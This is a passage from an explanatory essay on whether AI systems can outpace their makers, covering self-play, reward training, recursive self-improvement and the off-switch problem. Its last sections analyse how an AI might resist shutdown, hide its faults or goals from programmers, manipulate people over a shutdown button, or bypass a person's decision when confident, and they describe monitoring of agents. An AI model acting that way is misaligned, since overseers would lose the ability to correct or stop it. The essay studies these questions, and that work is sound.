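The resulting skill is very narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. The skill can also have gaps within a single game, because self-play covers only the kinds of position the program tends to reach. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that exploits such a gap. The attacker sets up a small group of stones, lures the program into surrounding it with a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. The program does not defend the ring until it is too late. One of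 the researchers, a Go expert, used this attack to beat programs that top professionals normally cannot beat. The expert won 14 of 15 games against one of them, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start.

### Practice on mathematics and code

Games suit this method because the rules determine who has won. Mathematics and programming share some of that advantage, since a computer can compare an answer with the known one, check a formal proof line by line or run a program on a set of tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the results of these checks verifiable rewards. Since 2024, developers have used them in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to produce reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

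Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the usual procedure. A model that has already learned from human text attempts the same problem several times. A checker gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training software then calculates each attempt's advantage:

A = (r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

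Training adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the two successes, even though no person demonstrated that reasoning.

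If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (A small constant in the full formula prevents division by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the problem, even though it would have to solve problems like this to get past its present limit. Self-play avoids this by supplying a well-matched opponent, but the difficulty of a fixed set of mathematics problems doesn't adjust to the learner.

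Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. They test this by allowing many attempts at each problem. If the trained model beats the original when each has one attempt, but not when each has 256, training has mainly made good answers more frequent. Cai and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Across five models, the usual procedure lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points on average. They also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled training did extend what a model could solve.

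Their own method gets past the limit. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the edge of what the model could solve, trained it briefly on a teacher's worked solutions, and then resumed practice with rewards. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose 9.8 percentage points above that of the original models. But a teacher supplied the missing steps, so this does not show a model surpassing everyone who taught it. The models were also small, and the problems came from school mathematics competitions, so neither finding necessarily holds for the largest systems.

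The checker sets a more basic limit. *SARL* (2026) points out that the method relies on tasks with objectively right answers, so it works poorly where the truth is ambiguous. No program can check whether a history book is fair or a business plan is wise the way it can check a sum. Even a good checker has the same weakness as Ashby's test for a good society, because software that passes every test can still fail in a case the tests leave out.

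### Learning from many people

Before any of this practice, developers train a language model to imitate by having it predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. A perfect imitator of one person would be exactly as good as that person, but a language model imitates many people, who can be better as a group than they are individually.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave this idea an exact form. Suppose that k experts, e₁ to eₖ, produce the data on which developers train a model m. A reward measures how good each answer is, and R is the average reward that an expert or a model earns on a set of test questions. The model achieves transcendence if

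R(m) > max(R(e₁), R(e₂), …, R(eₖ))

In words, its average reward exceeds that of the best single expert. Beating the average expert is not enough.

Exact imitation cannot achieve this if all the experts answer the same questions and contribute equally to the data. A model that copies such data perfectly gives each answer with the average of the experts' probabilities of giving it. Its reward is therefore the average of their rewards:

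R(m) = (R(e₁) + R(e₂) + … + R(eₖ)) / k

A system that exactly imitates a group of people performs at their average level, so it cannot outperform the best of them. If three chess players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, a system that imitates all three equally finds it 60% of the time, because it copies their mistakes as well as their good moves.

To do better, the model must stop imitating exactly. It gives every possible output a probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how the software chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each output as often as the model's probabilities indicate. Lower temperatures favour the likelier outputs, and near zero the software picks the likeliest one almost every time. When the data come from many experts, the likeliest answer is the one with the most support among them, so choosing it is like taking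 a vote.

A vote can be better than any of the voters. Take 11 people who answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The chance that exactly j of them are right is

C(11, j) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4¹¹⁻ʲ

where C(11, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of 11. Adding this up for j from 6 to 11 gives about 0.75. The majority is right about 75% of the time, though no voter is right more than 60% of the time. With 101 such voters the figure is about 98%.

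The result depends on the voters making different mistakes. If all 11 took their opinions from the same newspaper, they would be right or wrong together, so the majority would be right only 60% of the time. And if the voters were independent but each right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right even less often, about 25% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess, using only games between players below a chosen rating. A rating summarises a player's results as a number, which is higher for stronger players. The models never received the rules or a view of the board. At a temperature near zero, two models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. At high temperatures, the models did not exceed the players they had learned from,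 which fits the proof.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder. They blunder in different ways, so each blunder gets few votes and the sensible move gets the most.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the moves in its data vary less. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, which a vote can remove, but the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player is not like this. If stronger players tend to misunderstand the same things, a vote will preserve the misunderstanding. The researchers did find the least variety in the 1500 data, but they could measure it only in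 positions that occur often, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. Their explanation is therefore plausible but unproven.

They also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. In chess, the method made a large difference. Voting brought the models to a rating of about 1500, far below master level, while self-play took AlphaZero past the best chess program of its day.

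In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the term "skill denoising" for voting and add two other ways to combine what people know, skill selection and skill generalization. To study them, they invented facts about fictional people and places, which could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data, and had simulated experts write paragraphs about these facts.

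In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of the questions correctly, even though most of the experts were wrong about any given fact. This is possible because an answer can win a vote without a majority. If about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 are spread over dozens of wrong ones, the right answer still gets the most votes.

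Denoising fails when most people share a misconception, but selection can still work if the people who understand a subject write more about it than others do. The proof against exact imitation assumed that every expert contributes equally to every question, which isn't true here. If lawyers write most of the text about contracts, a model that imitates that text is mostly imitating lawyers. In the simulation, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but with enough experts who kept mainly to their own subjects, the model's answers were nearly all correct. Selection is probably the main reason a chatbot can answer questions about far more subjects than any one person can.

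Generalization is harder because no single expert knows the answer. Suppose one expert knows which town a woman was born in, and another knows which country the town is in. Neither can name the country of her birth, but a model trained on both might combine the facts. Abreu and colleagues found that their model correctly answered 34% of such questions, compared with 20% for a crude guess based on how often names occur together. When they let it write out the intermediate step, it correctly answered over 60%. Models can therefore answer questions that none of their sources could, but much less reliably than they repeat what one source knew.

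Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out skill discovery. Practice can lead to some of it, as AlphaGo Zero showed by finding new strategies in Go. Today's leading models first acquire a broad stock of human knowledge through imitation, then improve through practice where a computer can check the results. The order matters because a model that began practising mathematics from random weights, as AlphaZero did with chess, would fail every attempt and learn nothing.

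### Speed, memory and copies

A system can also outperform its makers by working faster and in many copies, even if it has no ideas they could not have had. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a test in which junior accountants mostly took between 30 minutes and three hours per attempt at a task, while Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, finished every attempt in under ten minutes. If a task takes a person two hours and a model ten minutes, one instance of the model does the work of 12 people, and a thousand instances do the work of 12,000. A team of ten people could not match that output even if each of them were better at the task than the model.

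Memory helps in a similar way. A second version of Samuel's checkers program simply stored positions from earlier games with their scores, which came from looking three moves ahead. When a new three-move search reached a stored position, the program had in effect looked six moves ahead. With some 53,000 stored positions, it played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved because new positions kept arising there. Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions.

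Many attempts are especially useful when a checker can pick out a correct answer. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in only one attempt out of 50. If 256 instances try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or more than 99%. The user then receives a solution that the model would almost always miss in a single attempt.

Without a checker, somebody has to read all 256 answers. A vote among the instances helps less than a vote among 256 people, because instances of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Copies also don't help much when the steps of a job must be done in order. A thousand instances can propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but if each experiment takes a year, the results will still take a year.

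### Where systems stand in late 2026

The most ambitious claims concern open research problems, which have no known answers to check them against. OpenAI announced this year that one of its systems had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. It later published hundreds of manuscripts on other problems. According to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, a Bulgarian news report, one mathematician accused the company of using his or her research unfairly, and others complained that OpenAI had turned their profession into unpaid checkers. The proofs look technically correct but are very hard to follow, and researchers may need years to go through them.

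The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that many of the manuscripts include proofs a computer can check. OpenAI says the others may contain errors. A computer can confirm that a formal proof follows from its premises, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. If proofs of well-known open problems survive this scrutiny, they will be better evidence than any test score that a system has surpassed people, because human experts had tried those problems and failed.

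Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a much broader claim at a conference in Abu Dhabi on 2 November. He said that AI is now generally smarter than the best scientists and that it had not been at the start of the year, according to the Indonesian news report *Sam Altman Sebut AI Kini Lampaui Ilmuwan Terbaik* (Jawa Pos, 2026). Dir.bg notes that he gave no specific evidence. Even the mathematical results, if they hold up, would support only part of his claim, because scientists also choose which questions to ask, design experiments and judge whether a surprising result is real.

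Results in professional work depend heavily on how well defined the task is. Barton compared models with 12 junior accountants on four simplified accounting tasks. The accountants averaged about 37%, and Claude Opus 5 beat even the best of them, scoring 100% on all 20 of its attempts. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the average accountant. The study is small and comes from Mercor, which does business with AI developers, but the gap is wide. In scientific programming, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than expert solutions on 86 of 100 tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (1 December 2026). Agents had up to 12 hours for each task and started from working programs, so the test measured how well they could improve a program, not whether they could come up with one.

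Scores fall sharply when a system has to find out for itself what matters. On 2 November the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of long assignments in eleven fields, each set in a simulated workplace with a default limit of eight hours. In one assignment, the model joins a private equity deal and has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed only 12% of the work overall and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters blocked some answers in biology and computer security, which explains part of the overall shortfall but not the zeros in finance and law. How far the models trail people depends on how many professionals would pass the same assignments, and experts often disagree even about how to mark such work.

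OpenAI's figures for its own research staff support this. Without human help, its agents now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). Their success rate is 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the software that runs finished models. They also have trouble planning experiments and judging what is worth doing, and their work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

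Machines have therefore clearly surpassed their makers at board games, and there is good evidence that they have done so in some well-defined professional tasks, such as accounting and scientific programming. No machine has surpassed its makers in general, despite Altman's claim. One that had would not fail most of a set of eight-hour assignments, or need its makers to correct so much of its work. But the gap is closing quickly. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 13% of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks, and by October they completed nearly three times as many.

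## Whether machines that design machines pull further ahead

So far, people have done most of the work of designing AI systems. If a machine became better at it than people, it could take over that work, and its lead over people might then grow without further human effort. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

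Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

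Some later writers quote this sentence without its ending, but the ending matters for the off-switch because Good expected people to learn from the machine itself how to control it. They would have to turn it on before they knew how to control it, and then decide whether to believe what it told them. Good still wanted them to hurry, since he thought human survival depended on building such a machine early.

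His first inference is sound, because his definition already covers designing machines. "Unquestionably" is harder to justify. A machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself, and even a long series of better machines might add up to only a small improvement.

### From human level to far beyond it

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that machines will far exceed human intelligence in three steps. First, he argued, there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average person. AI will soon lead to "AI+", a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI+ will soon lead to "AI++", a system as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He made an exception for "defeaters",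 such as a war that sets the technology back or a decision to stop.

To get from AI to AI+, people need a method they can improve. Having children already produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at conceiving them would not make them geniuses. Machine learning is more promising, because developers can usually improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

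The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument in more detail. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than they are, and its greater intelligence makes it a better designer. It can then build something better than the best machine people could build. Since people built it, it can build something better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

This shows that each machine improves on the last, but not by how much. Chalmers therefore needs what he calls the proportionality thesis: whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument.

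He also has an answer for people who, like Kelly, deny that intelligence is a single quantity. The argument needs only one ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, and a second that people care about and that rises with the first, such as scientific reasoning. But how closely two such abilities are linked is an open question. If machines became vastly better only at programming, they would be much less dangerous and much less useful than if their other abilities rose too.

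### The arithmetic of returns

Let g₁ be the fraction by which the first new generation of machines improves on the starting level, g₂ the fraction by which the second improves on the first, and so on. After n generations, their ability is the starting level multiplied by

(1 + g₁)(1 + g₂) … (1 + gₙ)

If each generation of machines has 10% more ability than the last, as the proportionality thesis would allow, ability grows by a factor of about 2.6 after ten generations and about 117 after fifty.

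Chalmers also describes the alternative, in which a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is still more intelligent than its maker, as Good expected, but ability levels off at about 21% above its starting point, and nearly all of that gain comes in the first ten generations. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), similarly says that a system whose gains halve each time can never more than double its intelligence. His figure fits a first gain of 50% if every gain is measured against the starting level, because 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on never add up to more than 100%.

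Shrinking gains do not always lead to a ceiling. If each generation's gain is 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), ability eventually passes any given level, but it takes more than 600 generations to double. The argument therefore depends on how fast the gains shrink as well as whether they do.

These sums count generations, and each generation could take years or days. Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which the machines only get faster. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. The total stays under four years, however many doublings there are. Physics would stop this at some point, but Chalmers sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere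 near the physical limits.

The percentages also depend on the scale. Chalmers and Walsh both note that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A claim that intelligence will "explode" therefore means little until somebody says what a machine with a higher score could do.

### Why the gains might shrink

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. Rapid growth often ends, and he cites a 1960 model in which continued growth would have made the world's population infinite by 2026.

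Thorstad's main reason for doubting that machines that design machines would keep pulling further ahead is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval in the United States for more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, the figure was less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but their research became eighteen times less productive. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them.

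The chip example is less discouraging than the drug one. Progress in chips continued for four decades because the industry kept adding researchers and money. If machines did the research, each improvement to them would add to the research effort, and a company could add more researchers by running more copies. The outcome then depends on whether research effort grows faster than ideas become scarce. The drug and crop examples cannot settle this, because a better drug or crop does not add to the research effort.

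Thorstad's objection to Bostrom is stronger. Bostrom calculates the rate of progress by dividing the effort put into improving a system by the difficulty of improving it. He considers a case in which effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I, while difficulty falls as 1/I. The rate of progress is then I ÷ (1/I), or I², which leads to infinite intelligence in a finite time. To support the falling difficulty, Bostrom supposes that capacity has been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the chip figures show that the effort was far from constant.

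Bottlenecks could also slow progress. If machines can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part could be building a chip factory or a power station. This is a good argument against infinite growth, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A machine might become hard to control without going much further than that.

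He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other fields, exponential increases in computing power have produced at best linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Chess ratings are a poor measure of this, however, because they are logarithmic. Each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

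Chalmers offers little evidence of his own for the proportionality thesis. He says that Turing designed a computer while an average person designed nothing important, even though the difference in their design ability was fairly small. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also doubts that the difference was small, since many people may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to do what he did. Both replies are convincing, and they leave the thesis with very little historical support.

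Walsh expected in 2017 that AI would surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he thought people might have to painfully program much of it. He adapted an idea from Vinge to argue that speed is different from ability, because a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. The argument works against anyone who relies on faster chips alone to make machines more intelligent. It works less well once a machine can already do research, because a competent researcher who thinks faster gets more done, at least until they have to wait for an experiment.

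Walsh also points out that for some problems, the work grows too fast for any computer to keep up. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. But people face the same limits, so a machine could reach them and still be far more intelligent than us.

His best objection is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at learning. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had greatly improved speech recognition, but a program that recognised speech well did nothing to improve deep learning, so human researchers had to do that. This was a fair description of AI in 2017, but AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building their successors.

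### Figures from inside the companies

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates with people in more than 90% of the work. It does not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

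Anthropic compiled these figures about itself from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* gave the same figure a month later. The rise since February is too large to dismiss, but it measures who does the work rather than how fast research advances. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but people still wait just as long for the experiments, progress may hardly speed up.

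Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the feedback itself. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added more researchers or computers, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplified condition, it happens when

r × e × c > 1

Here r is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort, e is how much research effort grows as models become more capable, and c is how much the models' capabilities grow as algorithms improve. An algorithm improves when it needs less computing power to reach the same capability.

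Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. They put c at about 6.5, using a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of how capable AI models are. For the condition to hold, e must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is therefore about 0.6, so AI is speeding up its own development but not enough to sustain an acceleration.

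This corrects Good's "unquestionably", because even full automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion if ideas became scarce quickly enough. But the result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year. With everything else in their formula unchanged, that estimate raises r to about 2.1 and the product to about 1.2, above the threshold. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower r again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

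The 9% is uncertain too, since it relies on what companies and their staff say about their own productivity. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic has reported roughly 4 times. Cunningham and colleagues find these numbers hard to interpret but consider the upward trend clear. Two of the paper's co-writers work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In a July note on the paper (METR, 2026), they called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

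An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI is better at some parts of the work than others. It already beats people at many optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but it still fails most complex debugging problems. In their model, AI can also improve rapidly at AI research without improving as much at other work. Chalmers worried that abilities might be weakly linked in this way.

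Better models can also speed up progress by earning money, which companies spend on more computers and data. This route is slower than improving algorithms. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback through algorithms might take a few months to transform AI, while other loops might take five to 20 years.

### How much time people would have

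The pace of improvement matters for the off-switch because people need time to notice a danger and act on it. Suppose this takes them six months and each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last. If a generation takes a year, they will be dealing with the machine that worried them or its immediate successor. If a generation takes two weeks, 13 generations will have passed, and the latest machine will be about 3.5 times as capable as the one that worried them. Like Wiener's factory owner, they may use a working switch too late.

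Thorstad notes that slower growth would give people more time to learn about AI systems and react to them. His argument against an intelligence explosion is therefore also a reason to think an off-switch could work.

People could use the time to stop the process. Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an explosion, it would most likely be a lack of motivation to continue or a deliberate effort to stop it. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States government would not try to stop it, because a foreign power might then get there first.

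The pace of progress may also be a poor warning. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from self-improvement with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the feedback is stronger, small improvements build on one another from one generation to the next. In the model, this can begin before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can also be rapid without it. People who wait for visible acceleration before they act could therefore start late.

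They would also have to notice what the machines were doing. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens and blocks about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person.

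## Why a machine might resist or accept being switched off

An off-switch protects nobody if the machine can stop people from using it. Russell argued that a machine can have a reason to do so without wishing to stay alive. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation is a subgoal of most other goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives Russell's short version of the argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

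Suppose a robot scores 1 for bringing a cup of coffee and 0 for failing. It succeeds 95% of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its expected score, or average over many trips, is 0.9 × 0.95, which is about 0.86. If it can disable the switch with no drawbacks, its expected score rises to 0.95. The robot earns no points for survival, and the calculation would be the same if it were delivering tea or parcels. But if disabling the switch took so long that a fifth of the coffees went cold and scored 0, the expected score would fall to 0.76, and the robot would do better to leave the switch alone.

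When researchers say that such a robot "prefers" an action or has an "incentive" to take it, they mean only that the action has a higher expected score.

Bostrom generalised the argument in 2012 as the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that some subgoals, such as staying in operation, help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Russell claims that a superintelligent machine will already have thought of the off-switch and taken steps against it. He compares switching it off to beating AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". His claim is about ability as well as incentives, because a machine with a reason to disable its switch, like the coffee robot, may not know how.

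Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that instrumental convergence supports much less than people think. Even if survival would help a machine reach one goal, the machine may have other goals that count against survival, such as respecting people's wishes. Anyone who predicts resistance therefore has to say what the machine's goals are and how it weighs them. Thorstad also considers only machines whose actions would lead to a catastrophe, which would badly set back many goals, including running a shop that depends on human customers.

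He is right that neither the thesis nor the thought experiments about cars and paper clips can show how often real machines would resist being switched off. Much of the later research is about whether developers could build a machine that has no reason to resist.

### Paying a machine to shut down

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues used the term "corrigible" for an agent that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. Such an agent doesn't deceive or manipulate them, it repairs a broken shutdown button or at least reports it, and any new agents it builds are corrigible too. Simple programs don't resist being shut down, because they cannot consider any alternative. The problem arises once an agent is capable enough to think of disabling its shutdown code or talking the programmers out of using it.

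Such an agent also has a reason to protect its goals. If it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal, adopting that goal would rate poorly under its current one. It might therefore hide the difference until the programmers can no longer correct it.

Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing an agent for deception or for blocking the button would leave it with something to gain by deceiving people, so it would look for a kind of deception the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this remedy to adding a cooling element that competes with the heating coil in a toaster that burns bread.

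They also considered rewarding the agent for shutting down. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent earns points for its normal work unless they press the button, in which case it earns a fixed reward for shutting down.

Choosing the reward is difficult. Suppose the work is worth 100 points, the reward for being switched off is 10, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can expect 55 points. If it gives up 5 points' worth of work to hide its faults, and this cuts the chance of a press to 10%, it can expect 86.5 points, so it gains by making a press less likely.

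If the reward for being switched off is raised to 200 points, the agent can expect 150 points by behaving normally. If it gives up 5 points' worth of work to alarm the programmers, and this raises the chance that they press the button to 90%, it can expect 189.5. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do harm on purpose to make people press the button.

A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives. The agent can then expect 100 points whether or not anybody presses the button, so giving up points to influence that choice would only lower its total. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had proposed making an AI indifferent in this way. In its scenario, a person with a detonator is ready to destroy the AI at the first hint that it is turning on people. An ordinary AI would have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, but an indifferent one would not.

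An agent that is indifferent to being switched off has no reason to keep the button working either. If the button breaks, the agent still expects 100 points, so even a small effort to repair it would lower the agent's score. The indifference also lasts only while both outcomes are worth the same. If the work turns out to be worth 110 points, the agent again gains by keeping people from the button. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

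Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defend building agents that seek shutdown, an approach that Soares and colleagues feared. If such an agent worked out how to escape human control and could reach its own off-button, it would press the button rather than harm anyone. Goldstein and Robinson worry less than Soares and colleagues do that the agent would manipulate people into shutting it down. Their argument is convincing when the agent can reach the button more easily than it can frighten people into pressing it. But an agent that can always reach the button has little reason to do any work first, so developers would have to keep the button out of its reach, and manipulation would then become attractive.

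### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Russell, tried to give the machine an incentive to accept human oversight. In their off-switch game, the machine's only goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to her. It can act without consulting her, propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the machine off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

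The machine's incentive to defer to her is

Δ = E[πU] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the expected value and π is the chance that she allows the action, which can depend on what it is worth to her. E[πU] is the value of deferring, and the rest is the value of the best thing the machine could do without asking. If Δ is positive, the machine does best to leave the decision to her.

Suppose the machine assigns an 80% chance to the action being worth +10 to her and a 20% chance to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If she never makes mistakes, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The machine does better by deferring even though it estimates that the action is probably good.

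If she makes the wrong choice 30% of the time, deferring is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 20 = 4.4, which is still slightly better than acting. If she makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, deferring is worth only 3.2, so the machine bypasses her. The two options are equal when she is wrong a third of the time. Even when the machine bypasses her, it has no hostile aim and is acting for her benefit as far as it can tell.

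The machine tolerates fewer human mistakes as it becomes more confident. If it thinks there is a 99% chance that the action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 9.7, and deferring to a faultless person is worth 9.9. It will therefore bypass a person who errs more than about 2% of the time. If it is completely certain, it gains nothing by asking and will bypass anyone who might make a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes the right result. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the child an off-switch. An adult may know something that the car doesn't, but a toddler is unlikely to understand what is wrong or what to do about it.

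Developers could try to make the machine more willing to defer by making it less confident than its evidence justifies, but this can make it useless. With the original odds and a person who errs 40% of the time, acting at once is worth 4 on average. If developers make the machine believe that the good and bad outcomes are equally likely, acting will seem to be worth −5 and deferring −1, so the machine will switch itself off and do nothing for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

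The game shows that a machine can have a good reason to accept an off-switch, but only under strong assumptions. The machine must be trying to benefit the person and must treat her decision as evidence of what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random, the machine would learn nothing by waiting for her decision. The game also assumes that asking her has no downside, that there is only one round, and that her decision is the machine's only further source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the machine had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

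The machine must also be uncertain about what its goal should be, not just how to reach it. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent whose developers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out how. The agent has a reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. Its goal is mistaken, and being unsure how to reach that goal doesn't make the agent question it.

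### When people make mistakes or know less

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed human mistakes by assuming that the machine's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that people mostly err when little is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that neither assumption is necessary. The machine's choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. If acting at once is better than switching off, the machine should defer whenever the harm the person would prevent exceeds the benefit she would block.

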